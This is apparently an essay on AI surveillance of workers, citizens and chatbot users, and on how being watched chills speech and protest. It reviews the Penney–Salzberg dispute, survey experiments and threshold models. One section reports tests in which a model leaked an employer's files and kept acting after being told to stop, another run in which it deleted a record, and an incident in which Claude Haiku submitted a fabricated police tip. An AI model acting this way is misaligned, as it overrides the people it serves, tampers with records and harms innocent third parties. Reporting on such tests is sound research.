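Employers also use software to monitor what workers write. CNBC reported in 2024 that Walmart, Delta, Starbucks and other large companies were using a product called Aware to analyse messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware said its data covered about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. Its tool for measuring mood reported on groups without naming anyone, but a separate tool could identify individuals when it found threats or other risky behaviour. Whether a worker who complained about a new policy stayed anonymous therefore depended on which tool the employer used and how it was set up.

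AI monitoring has more recently extended to workers' tone. In early 2026 Burger King was testing an AI assistant in restaurant workers' headsets that, among other things, checks whether they say "please" and "thank you". The company described it as a coaching tool. Managers could always overhear some of a worker's conversations with customers, but the headset can monitor every order.

General-purpose AI agents may read more than any dedicated monitoring product, because people give them access to get work done. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on AI companies' internal systems, notes that research agents there can read files and Slack messages, and that AI monitors can read human users' logs. An employer who has installed an agent for coding or scheduling has therefore already paid to collect and store the data that monitoring needs, and for much of the work of interpreting it.

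The employer's systems don't capture a talk in the car park or the warehouse workers' meeting in the pub unless someone brings a recording device. Remote workers have fewer such places because most of their contact with colleagues goes through the employer's software.

### Government screening of social media

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) collects examples of American agencies using AI to read public posts under administrations of both parties. In 2021 a U.S. Postal Service programme tracked posts on right-leaning networks about protests against lockdowns and 5G masts. In 2025 ICE sought contractors to sort posts into positive, neutral and negative, and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine the accounts of student visa holders. The ICE example is weaker than the other two because a call for contractors shows only what an agency wants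 to do.

Some agencies join these records to others. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, describes ELITE, an ICE app built by the data company Palantir. The app maps possible deportation targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their listed address is to be current. Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which campaigns against such systems, and bases the description of the app on reporting by 404 Media. Epstein also claims that such software picks out criticism of the administration as "suspicious activity", but this is more contested, and the article gives less detail for it.

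Intelligence agencies reveal even less. Privacy International had to rely on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches for *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026), which finds that the agencies "appear to be using AI" to make sense of huge quantities of data and can "likely" map relationships and predict movements. Some evidence about China comes from OpenAI, which found that a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked for help editing reports on covert online operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI took this as a sign of a large and sustained police effort to suppress dissent.

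Ball's article combines many of these pieces in a hypothetical scenario where the American government crushes a protest before it starts. Ball's claim that all the technology for this "already exists, and is already in widespread use" is true of only some of it.

| Part of the scenario | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies buy data on Americans in bulk | Documented. The FBI's director confirmed it to Congress, as Schneier and Cohn report |
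| Software links protesters' anonymous accounts to their names | Works in researchers' tests, but misses many people |
| The FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that join private protest groups | Hypothetical. An Arizona county bought a smaller product of this kind |
| Cameras alert police when a listed person walks past | Documented in London, with a watchlist |
| Police combine all of this to make mass arrests | Hypothetical |

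The Arizona product, sold by Massive Blue, provides AI-run fake accounts for talking to suspects. 404 Media and *Wired* reported in 2025 that the company's examples included a persona meant for contact with protesters, and that the county knew of no resulting arrests. Ball is right that budgets and policy now matter more than invention. But the scenario assumes that someone has already done the hard work of joining several agencies' systems, getting reliable results and acting on them in a single evening.

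### Chats with AI assistants

People tell chatbots things they would not post, and many treat the chat as private. The company that runs the chatbot can read it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company looks for danger:

1. Automated systems scan what users write. They include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories, and tools that compare uploaded files with known illegal ones.
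2. Trained staff read the conversations that the systems flag, along with the surrounding context, and dismiss them, ban the user or pass them on.
3. Investigators examine the most serious cases, sometimes with advice from mental health experts.
4. OpenAI tells the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have named a target, a method and a time.

The scanning covers far more conversations than any human could read, but few are referred to law enforcement. OpenAI made just over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how many it had made before. Without the number of false alarms, outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few. OpenAI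 has promised a first safety report in early 2027.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Governments also made 794 requests to OpenAI for user data in that half-year, up from 309 in the previous six months, according to that page and OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Of the 794, 146 were for the content of users' conversations or files.

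Some of the referrals that have become public are better supported by other evidence than others. In one case, a 25-year-old Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, according to a *USA Today* account relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). When police visited the woman, she had screenshots of many harassing and threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

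In a second Florida case, the chat was the main evidence. A woman told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and the next day wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that software flagged the messages, staff read them and Anthropic told the police. She later said that she used AI like a diary, but prosecutors charged her with a felony.

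Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes a man who told Claude he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he was joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. Brinsa does not think Anthropic should have kept quiet, but objects that it has not published its threshold for reporting users. The company's privacy policy says only that it may share data when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm.

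Police may also see only the user's side of a conversation. In the case of the ex-girlfriend, they received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Police held a Brazilian farmer for 54 days over chats about killing his son, and his lawyer also complains that they saw only the farmer's messages. Without the replies, an investigator cannot tell whether the user or the chatbot brought up violence, or whether the user was writing a story with it.

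Not reporting a user to the police also carries risks. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. It later wrote to Canada's AI minister, promising direct contacts with Canadian police and a review of how it judges whether a risk is imminent and credible. Cases like this give companies a strong reason to report more people.

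An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. When people run such a model on their own computer, no company can scan their conversations with it, because the conversations never pass through a company's servers.

### AI agents that report people

In each of the American cases above, an employee decided to call the police. An AI agent with access to email or the web could skip that step. So far, the evidence that agents report people unprompted comes almost entirely from tests.

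In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 control of a laptop belonging to Marcus, the fictional founder of a failing startup. Marcus wanted a notice to investors to understate how much money was left, which would hide a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model found the records and sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the startup's closure. Marcus told it to stop, but it later warned the investors not to rely on the notice. In another run, it deleted the line that recorded the payment. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, so these runs show that both behaviours can occur but are weak evidence of how often they would in an ordinary office.

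Other tests also gave mixed results. *Why did my model do that?* describes a model that was asked to improve a funding email for a company whose main client used the company's product to monitor and target a population. The model sometimes added a warning to investors, sometimes refused, and sometimes just polished the email. For *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked 16 models to help a company suppress evidence of crimes, and most did. Four consistently behaved well, though they may have recognised the test. A worker therefore cannot rely on an agent to keep a secret or to expose a crime.

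*AIs as Whistleblowers* proposes training agents to report misconduct properly, making claims that match the strength of the evidence. It focuses mainly on AI companies, where an agent might be the only witness to something dangerous. But such an agent must keep judging the people it works with, and they would have to be careful what they say around it.

One false report did get out of a test in July 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, carry out tasks on random websites. Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted an invented eyewitness account through the tip form. It was not informing on a user, and no one had asked it to accuse anybody. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told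 Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the notification went to the police's spam folder, and that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its logs ten weeks later.

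## How being watched changes what people say and do

The Florida woman who used Claude like a diary had written about violence, but news of her arrest may also make other people careful about typing things that are legal. Researchers call this a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or conduct because they fear someone is watching and may hold it against them.

Chilling effects are hard to measure because nobody can record a remark that someone decided not to make. Researchers can ask people whether they have held back, but memories are unreliable, and people who dislike surveillance have a reason to exaggerate. Frederick Schauer, the law professor who wrote the classic account of chilling effects in 1978, admitted that its assumptions about human behaviour were "most likely unprovable" (Jonathon Penney, *Chilling Effects*, 2016).

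### Why people hold back

Schauer's account rests on fear of legal punishment. Police and courts make mistakes, so even people who stay within the law run some risk of an investigation. Someone curious about how car bombs work may skip the encyclopedia article to avoid having to explain their curiosity to a police officer.

Another explanation is fear of isolation. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet, which makes their view look rarer than it is and silences still more people. She called this the spiral of silence. Social pressure from neighbours and colleagues is enough to cause it, even without police. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, a 2026 Swiss study by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, distinguishes it from chilling effects in the strict sense, where awareness of surveillance adds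 to ordinary social discomfort.

A third theory, which Penney has developed in work up to 2025, treats chilling effects as a form of conformity. On this view, people who are watched not only say less but also gradually come to behave as those with power over them seem to expect. An employee who knows that software monitors the company's chat may stop complaining about a new policy and then start praising it. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, quote a student whose exams were monitored by AI: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Social scientists use the term preference falsification for cases where people publicly state a view they do not hold because of social or political pressure.

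The theories imply different remedies. If people fear punishment, a believable promise not to prosecute should restore speech, but it does nothing for a worker who fears the contempt of colleagues. If Penney is right about conformity, researchers who measure only how often people stay silent will underestimate the effect of being watched, because people who say what is expected of them seem to be speaking freely.

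### A simple model of the decision to speak

Let b be what speaking is worth to a person, p the chance of punishment and c the cost of that punishment. The person speaks when

b > p × c

The monitoring chain determines p, which was one in 32, or about 3 percent, in the earlier made-up example. Suppose punishment would harm the speaker 20 times as much as speaking would benefit them. The speaker will then accept any risk below 5 percent, so they speak. If AI makes the interpreting and identifying steps certain to succeed, p rises to one in eight, or 12.5 percent, and the same person keeps quiet, although the law and the punishment haven't changed.

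Like the prisoners in Bentham's panopticon, speakers respond to how likely they think they are to be monitored, so people who don't know about a real microphone keep talking.

Permanent records raise p, the chance that a remark gets its author into trouble, by giving the watcher more time. Suppose a recorded remark has a 2 percent chance of causing trouble each year. Over 30 years, the chance that it causes trouble at some point is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If the recorder deletes the remark after a month, the chance is less than 0.2 percent. For the speaker who accepts only risks below 5 percent, even three years is too long to keep the record, because the chance is then about 6 percent.

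The 45 percent depends on the yearly risk staying constant. If interest in the remark faded so that the risk halved every year, the total over 30 years would be only about 4 percent. The yearly risk could also rise, because searching old archives is getting cheaper and a later government may punish what an earlier one ignored. People may care less about trouble that is decades away, which would make them bolder than the formula implies.

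A third option is conformity, or saying what the watcher wants to hear. Suppose conforming brings a reward of 4 if the watcher notices, with the same probability p, and always causes discomfort of 1. As before, honest speech is worth 1 and punishment takes away 20. Honest speech is then the best choice when p is below 5 percent, silence is best between 5 and 25 percent, and conformity is best above 25 percent. The numbers are invented, and if conforming were less uncomfortable, people might go straight from honesty to conformity. But conformity is rewarded only when someone is watching, so more observation makes it more attractive while also making dissent more dangerous.

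### What people read after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), about the mass surveillance of internet traffic. Public awareness of surveillance rose suddenly that month without a sudden increase in surveillance itself, so researchers could test whether people's behavior changed after they learned of it.

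Penney counted more than 81 million visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The articles matched the terrorism keywords that the U.S. Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly on the unlikely side.

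The analysis fits one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × after + β₃ × months since June 2013 + error

Here "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the existing monthly trend, β₂ is the sudden jump or drop, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney added total traffic to English Wikipedia as a control, in case people were using the site less overall.

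| Articles | Sudden drop in monthly views | Share of May 2013 views | Trend after June 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 853,586 | 29% | No significant change |
| 47, without the article on Hamas | 540,318 | 18% | From rising by 30,367 a month to falling by 33,226 |
| 31 rated most sensitive | 262,075 | 27% | From rising to falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | 1,099 | Negligible | No significant change |

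The headline drop in views is reported as both "nearly 30 percent" and "20 percent" because the first figure includes the Hamas article and the second does not. Readers rushed to that article in November 2012 and July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. July 2014 was the second-last month in the data, so the surge raised the end of the later trend line and lowered its starting point in June 2013. This made the sudden drop look larger and hid the decline that followed. The lower figure is better, although it is closer to 18 percent than 20. Penney also gives a figure of 19.5 percent, which compares average monthly views before and after the leaks, but the averages in the paper give 19.0.

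Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in Google searches across 41 countries. *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (Penney, 2018), a statement written for a lawsuit, reports that searches for terms that might worry people who knew about the surveillance fell by about 4 percent. Some of those searches may have moved elsewhere. Festic and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, rose strongly from June 2013.

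Surveys from the same period suggest much larger effects. Penney cites a poll by PEN, a writers' organisation, in which 28 percent of 520 American writers said they had curtailed or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance, and 16 percent said they had avoided searching for controversial topics. In a Pew survey in the winter of 2014–15, 87 percent of American adults had heard of the programmes, and 34 percent of those said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. A Wikipedia editor told other researchers about holding back sensitive additions to the article on Snowden in case someone traced who had made them. But writers who answer a poll about surveillance are probably more worried about it than most people, and people who change a privacy setting haven't necessarily stopped saying anything.

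### The dispute in court

Penney wrote the declaration for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had sued the NSA over Upstream, its programme of tapping the main cables of the American internet. American courts have been reluctant to count a chilling effect as an injury, and the foundation hoped the page views would help prove that it had been injured. The government hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond, and he called Penney's method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased" in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019). Penney defended it three weeks later in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019).

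Salzberg first argued that if readership had climbed until the leaks and then dropped, most individual articles should have peaked in May 2013. Only two of the 48 did, while 35 peaked earlier and 11 later. This is a weak objection, because a single news story can determine an article's peak month. If every month were equally likely to be the peak, one or two articles would peak in May by chance. Penney replied that his study never assumed a peak in May and that combining articles is the normal way to remove such noise.

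Another of Salzberg's criticisms is mistaken. He argued that about 95 percent of the monthly totals should fall inside Penney's 95 percent confidence interval, and complained that only half did. But that interval shows the uncertainty in the trend line's position, and individual months can scatter widely around the line even when its position is well established.

Salzberg's objection about timing is much stronger. Penney set the break in his model at June 2013 and tested whether the periods before and after it differed. When Salzberg moved the break to May or April, he again found a significant reversal. Views of the 47 articles peaked in April, before Snowden's disclosures. Penney replied that Salzberg had not tested which date fitted best, and ran that comparison for breaks in March, April, May and June. But even if June fits best, that would only help to date the decline. It wouldn't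 show that the disclosures caused it, because other things happened in the same months.

In April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, views of the article on ammonium nitrate, a chemical reportedly used in the bomb, reached 138,363, and views of "Jihad" more than doubled. Salzberg pointed out that Penney had removed the Hamas article because of a war but had not adjusted for Boston. Penney then replaced the ammonium nitrate spike with an average of the months on either side and still found a rise followed by a fall. He also showed the same pattern in the articles on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs and car bombs, which, with ammonium nitrate, were the four that people had rated most sensitive. But a bombing would send readers to those articles too, so it is hard to tell from them whether views fell because of fear of the NSA or fading interest in Boston.

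Penney's model also fails to adjust for the time of year. People read these articles less in summer, and summer months made up six of the 15 months after the leaks but only three of the 17 before. The comparison articles on security agencies support him a little, since a summer lull should have affected them too and they hardly dipped in June. But Salzberg objected that they are a poor comparison because their readership, unlike that of the terrorism articles, had not been rising before the leaks. He also found that visits to Wikipedia's home page fell after June 2013. Penney answered that this fall was smaller.

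Salzberg argued from the four most-read articles, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, that nothing special happened in June 2013. Penney accused him of cherry-picking, because people had rated those topics among the least sensitive. But Penney's headline figures include the same four articles, so the objection weakens both sides' evidence. The 31 most sensitive of the 47 articles had only a third of the total views in May 2013. Subtracting their drop from the drop for all 47 leaves a fall of roughly 14 percent for the less sensitive articles, compared with 27 percent for the sensitive ones. That gap of about 13 points is a better guess at the size of the chilling effect than either headline number, but it is rough, because Penney estimated the two drops separately and the news from Boston may account for part of the gap.

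Salzberg also collected views from July 2015 to November 2018 and found that average readership had returned to about its highest levels before the leaks. These figures come from a different tool, which may count views differently, and terrorist attacks such as those in Paris in November 2015 would have increased readership. Still, the figures give little support to Penney's suggestion of a "possibly even permanent" decline. Salzberg adds that any fixed list of topics becomes outdated. The keywords dated from 2011 and did not include the Islamic State, whose article later drew more than 600,000 views a month.

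He was also right that the data cannot tie any effect to Upstream in particular. That was important for the lawsuit, but it has little bearing on whether news of surveillance deters readers. Given the three declarations, it is still likely that some people avoided sensitive articles for a while after June 2013, and Marthews and Tucker's result from a different website supports this. However, neither Penney's exact percentages nor the claim of a lasting effect is reliable.

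### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

An experiment avoids most of these problems because the researcher randomly chooses who is reminded of surveillance and when. In a 2016 study by communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, which Penney describes, participants read terms of agreement warning that others might intercept their online activity. They became less willing to give political opinions, especially ones they thought were unpopular. Fear of surveillance and fear of isolation may therefore reinforce each other.

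Festic and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, 19 times in all, participants saw a notification and a short news article. Each time, they were randomly given either a version about data collection, with a 70 percent chance, or one on the same subject that didn't mention it. For example, one article covered new abortion bans in American states, while the data collection version described women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used against them. Participants then said how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on the subject online. The researchers also asked them to search for information about it and, for some subjects, to answer a personal question. Participants were told the study was about reading news.

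After the articles about data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale than after the other articles, about half the 0.36-point gap between women and men. The odds of feeling comfortable searching fell by 13 percent, and the odds of feeling comfortable with the personal question fell by 23 percent. If 60 people in 100 would normally feel comfortable searching, a 13 percent fall in the odds leaves about 57.

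Reactions varied, and a few people seem to have become more comfortable after a reminder. A possible explanation is the psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance, which holds that people may want to use a freedom more when they feel someone is threatening it.

Festic and colleagues also compared participants with one another. Those who by chance received more of the surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but there was no significant difference in their comfort with sharing opinions or answering personal questions. The comparison could have missed an effect of repeated exposure because participants' exposure varied so little. Everyone had the same 70 percent chance of receiving a surveillance article each time, so most people received between 11 and 15 of them. For sharing opinions, the estimated difference between no exposure and constant exposure was a fall of 0.42,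 with a margin of error from a fall of more than 0.9 to a slight rise.

It is also unclear why the articles made participants less comfortable sharing opinions. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 on a five-point scale, much less than they lowered comfort. Most participants already felt watched, so the articles may have made them think about surveillance without changing their beliefs. Or an article about period-tracking data may be more uncomfortable to discuss than one about a new law.

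In Switzerland, few people risk arrest for their opinion of a health app. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) tested the effect in Kazakhstan, where the danger is real. In 2019 the government briefly made people install a certificate that let it decrypt their internet traffic, and security forces killed hundreds of people during the protests of January 2022.

Karpa surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023. One group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read only the usual instructions. All three groups then answered questions about whether three politically sensitive things were justified: protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid sanctions, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They could choose "prefer not to answer", which Karpa counted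 as self-censorship. A fourth question, about working more than 50 hours a week, served as a check.

Reminding people of surveillance raised refusals to answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points, from about 31 percent. Most of the increase came from the question about protests. The effect was borderline significant for the question about the invasion and not statistically significant for the one about sanctions. The reminder had no effect on refusals to answer the question about working hours.

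People who followed foreign media reacted more strongly, with an increase of 6.1 points compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa's explanation is that they have a better idea of which opinions are dangerous, which fits the theory that people fear punishment. They were still more outspoken than others overall. People who relied on domestic media may also have been so silent already that a reminder could add little.

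The protest question is also a small test of the conformity theory. After the reminder, the share who called protests justified fell by 2.5 points, but the share who called them unjustified also fell, by 1.4 points. If fear had mainly produced obedient answers, the second share should have risen. People seem to have stayed silent rather than give insincere answers, at least when the survey allowed it. Staying silent may be harder in a public meeting or a workplace chat.

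The promise of encryption had no effect. Karpa suggests that either people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, or the message was too weak. Kazakhs who remembered the certificate may also have had no reason to believe a stranger's assurance. If so, people will not speak freely again in a private space until they have good reason to trust that it is private.

### Studies that found little or nothing

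Festic and colleagues also list several studies with weak or null results. Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than seven million comments on ten German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech. The share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but people did not write fewer comments or change their tone. But that law was about removing posts, and people may worry less about having their posts deleted than about having them kept.

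Mak and colleagues (2024) questioned 504 people in Hong Kong before and after the national security law came into force and found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but those who were afraid also managed their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political activity. Perhaps they moved their conversations to smaller audiences. People afraid of the law may also have been careful about what they told the researchers.

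Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) studied 500 people, mostly female students in Austria, and taught some of them how companies collect data or how to protect themselves. Neither lesson significantly changed participants' behaviour, and those who learned about data collection held back less over time. Learning how tracking works may make it feel more predictable, whereas a news story about someone whose data was used against them makes it feel dangerous.

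Results from elsewhere also limit how widely the theories apply. In a 2024 survey of 484 Turkish users of X, people who felt watched by the government were less willing to speak out, while whether they thought most people agreed with them made no difference. That supports fear of punishment over fear of isolation, at least in Turkey. A 2013 survey of Americans suggested the opposite, since people who thought they held a minority view of the Snowden leaks were less willing to discuss them in any setting, including in person. Both fears are probably real, and which one dominates may depend on whether the government or the neighbours can do more harm.

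### Human and algorithmic watchers

In most of these studies, participants imagined that a government or company was watching them. Schlund and Zitek asked whether it matters if the watcher is a person or an AI. In one experiment, 157 students met in small groups on Zoom to invent themes for an amusement park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. The AI was actually a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, the watcher told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on the next task.

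Students with the supposed AI watcher averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those with a human watcher. Afterwards, 31 percent of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7 percent of the human group. In a repeat with 117 participants, Schlund and Zitek had the watcher stay on the call throughout and send messages in writing in both conditions. The gap narrowed to 6.2 ideas against 7.7. People under AI monitoring also felt less free to act as they chose, which helped explain their complaints but not their lower output.

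Schlund and Zitek think people feel less free when monitored by an algorithm rather than a person because they expect the algorithm to miss the context of what they do, so they feel safe only if they behave in a narrow range of ways. They asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm reviewed their calls. When the review was for judging performance, people felt less free under the algorithm. When it was only for giving helpful feedback, the difference was no longer significant.

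None of the four experiments included unwatched participants, so they cannot show how much either kind of watcher inhibited participants. At least three of the four also date from 2021 and 2022, when most people had never talked to a capable chatbot. Workers who know that a model can understand jokes and sarcasm might feel less misunderstood by it, but might also have more to hide from it.

### From brief reminders to constant monitoring

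The effects in the randomized experiments are real but small. Reading a paragraph about surveillance makes a few people in a hundred decline to answer a question, or makes participants slightly less comfortable. In the simple model, it changes the choice only of people who already found speaking barely worth the risk.

A small average effect can still matter to a group that depends on someone speaking first. If each of the twenty warehouse workers in the pub became 3.3 percentage points more likely to stay quiet, as in Kazakhstan, and they decided independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one person who would have spoken stayed quiet. The effect on dissent could be larger if the people most likely to start it are also the most alert to danger, as Karpa's foreign-media users were.

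It is unclear whether constant monitoring would have a larger or smaller effect than a single reminder. Over the six weeks, the Swiss participants' comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points, more than a single reminder lowered it. They may have got used to the subject or come to trust the university that ran the study. But they became less willing to answer personal questions, and in group discussions afterwards, some said they held back more in everyday life than they had in the study. Everyone in these experiments had lived with online tracking for years, so the researchers measured only the added effect of one more reminder.

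None of these studies measures life under continuous AI monitoring, where software interprets every conversation and people see colleagues or neighbours punished for what it finds. Research on the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, comes closer to lifelong surveillance, but the Stasi relied on human informers. Employers could provide better evidence by introducing AI monitoring in randomly chosen offices and letting researchers compare the staff with those in similar, unmonitored offices for a year or more. The researchers would need to record what people said and how often they stayed silent, without adding to the monitoring themselves.

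## Why dissent and moral change have depended on unobserved places

The experiments on self-censorship tested people deciding alone whether to speak, but dissent usually starts with people talking to one another. The political scientist James Scott studied where those conversations happen. In a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, he found that poor villagers who were polite to the rich in person were scathing about them in private.

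Scott later called the polite version the public transcript, "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate". The hidden transcript is what subordinates say "beyond direct observation by powerholders". *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), which quotes both definitions, mentions back streets, slave quarters and rice paddies as typical settings.

People need a place to create a hidden transcript because nobody can create one alone. A warehouse worker who thinks the foreman is shaving minutes off everyone's hours may have miscounted. In the back room of a pub, twenty workers can compare payslips and agree on what the foreman is doing, and one of them can practise confronting him. A Dissident Voice commentary on Scott describes such sites as places to discuss, rehearse and resist, and adds that elites try to take them away and keep people isolated. Southern US states banned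 many gatherings of enslaved people unless a white person was present, so enslaved people held prayer meetings in the woods at night.

But people also perform for their equals. A worker who would happily accept the company's offer may keep quiet in a room full of strikers. Complaining among friends may relieve anger that would otherwise lead to action. civilresistance.info's guide to Scott's 1990 book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* notes that other writers have critically examined his account of how everyday resistance might turn into open revolt.

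Researchers on social movements use a related term, free spaces, for settings where people can meet and organise outside the control of those they oppose. Sara Evans and Harry Boyte popularised the term in 1986, with black churches in the American South among their examples. The sociologist Francesca Polletta objected in 1999 that it grouped very different settings together and overstated the role of the space itself. Many of the black churches had run their own affairs for decades without producing a protest movement, so privacy from white officials cannot have been enough to start one.

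*Creating and Maintaining Free Spaces in the Radical Left* (2023), based on long-term fieldwork with a left-libertarian movement in Sweden, finds that activists have to create and maintain free spaces, and that they treat this as a political goal. Movements that used to meet unmonitored only because listening in was too expensive may now have to do the same.

### How private talk can start a protest

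People also learn from private talk how many others agree with them, which they often cannot learn from public statements. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In the model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side in public against the discomfort of misrepresenting what they think. Each person ignores the benefits of a better government, because one person's stance has almost no effect on who rules.

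While the opposition looks weak, joining it is risky, so its sympathisers hide their support and it continues to look weak. A minor event that makes it look slightly stronger can prompt the boldest sympathisers to join openly, which makes joining safer for the rest. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

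*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already shown that one person can determine whether a protest spreads. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first protester. A newspaper would report that the first crowd was furious and the second contented, although they differ only in one person's threshold.

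In general, if r(t) is the share of people protesting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The protest stops growing when F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already there.

A private conversation can let the protest spread through the second crowd, where two people now have a threshold of 2. If they agree beforehand to go together, each can count on seeing two others, the instigator and the friend. That makes three protesters, enough for the person with threshold 3 to join, and the rest follow.

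| Crowd | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 1 |
| Same, after the two people with threshold 2 agree to go together | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 100 |

To reach that agreement, each of the two has to admit, with no crowd to hide in, that they want to protest. If they suspect someone is listening, they might never raise the subject. Private talk can reveal people's thresholds and also lower them. If workers promise to share their savings with anyone the company sacks, being sacked does less financial harm, so some of them become willing to join a smaller strike.

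Monitoring can also raise thresholds directly. Granovetter assumed that joining gets safer as a crowd grows, because each person's chance of arrest falls. Suppose the police can punish only five people, chosen at random, and someone will accept any risk below 5 percent, like the speaker in the earlier example. That person will join a crowd of more than 100. If face recognition lets the police punish 50 people, the crowd must exceed 1,000, and if they can identify and fine everyone present, no crowd is big enough.

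Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that the collapse to a single protester depends on people following their thresholds exactly. They gave each person a probability of protesting instead:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already protesting, and m is how strictly people follow their thresholds. With m set at 0.2, someone waiting for one more person still joins 45 percent of the time. In simulations with this much randomness, a single gap in the thresholds mostly stopped mattering.

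Monitoring would therefore make little difference if it frightened only one person, but it would still matter if it frightened everyone. With thresholds from 0 to 99, the formula implies that nearly four people on average will protest in the first round, before seeing anyone else do it. Raising every threshold by 20 cuts that average to 0.1. These results describe imaginary crowds, since Granovetter did not test the model on real ones.

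### Lawbreaking that nobody noticed

Marlinspike (2013), founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* that discussing a law without breaking it is not enough to change it. Marlinspike asks readers to imagine that police in Minnesota, Colorado and Washington had caught every lawbreaker since the 1850s. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but its sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. Marlinspike doubts that voters would have wanted either change if nobody had ever seen a same-sex couple or tried marijuana, because "we can only desire based on what we know".

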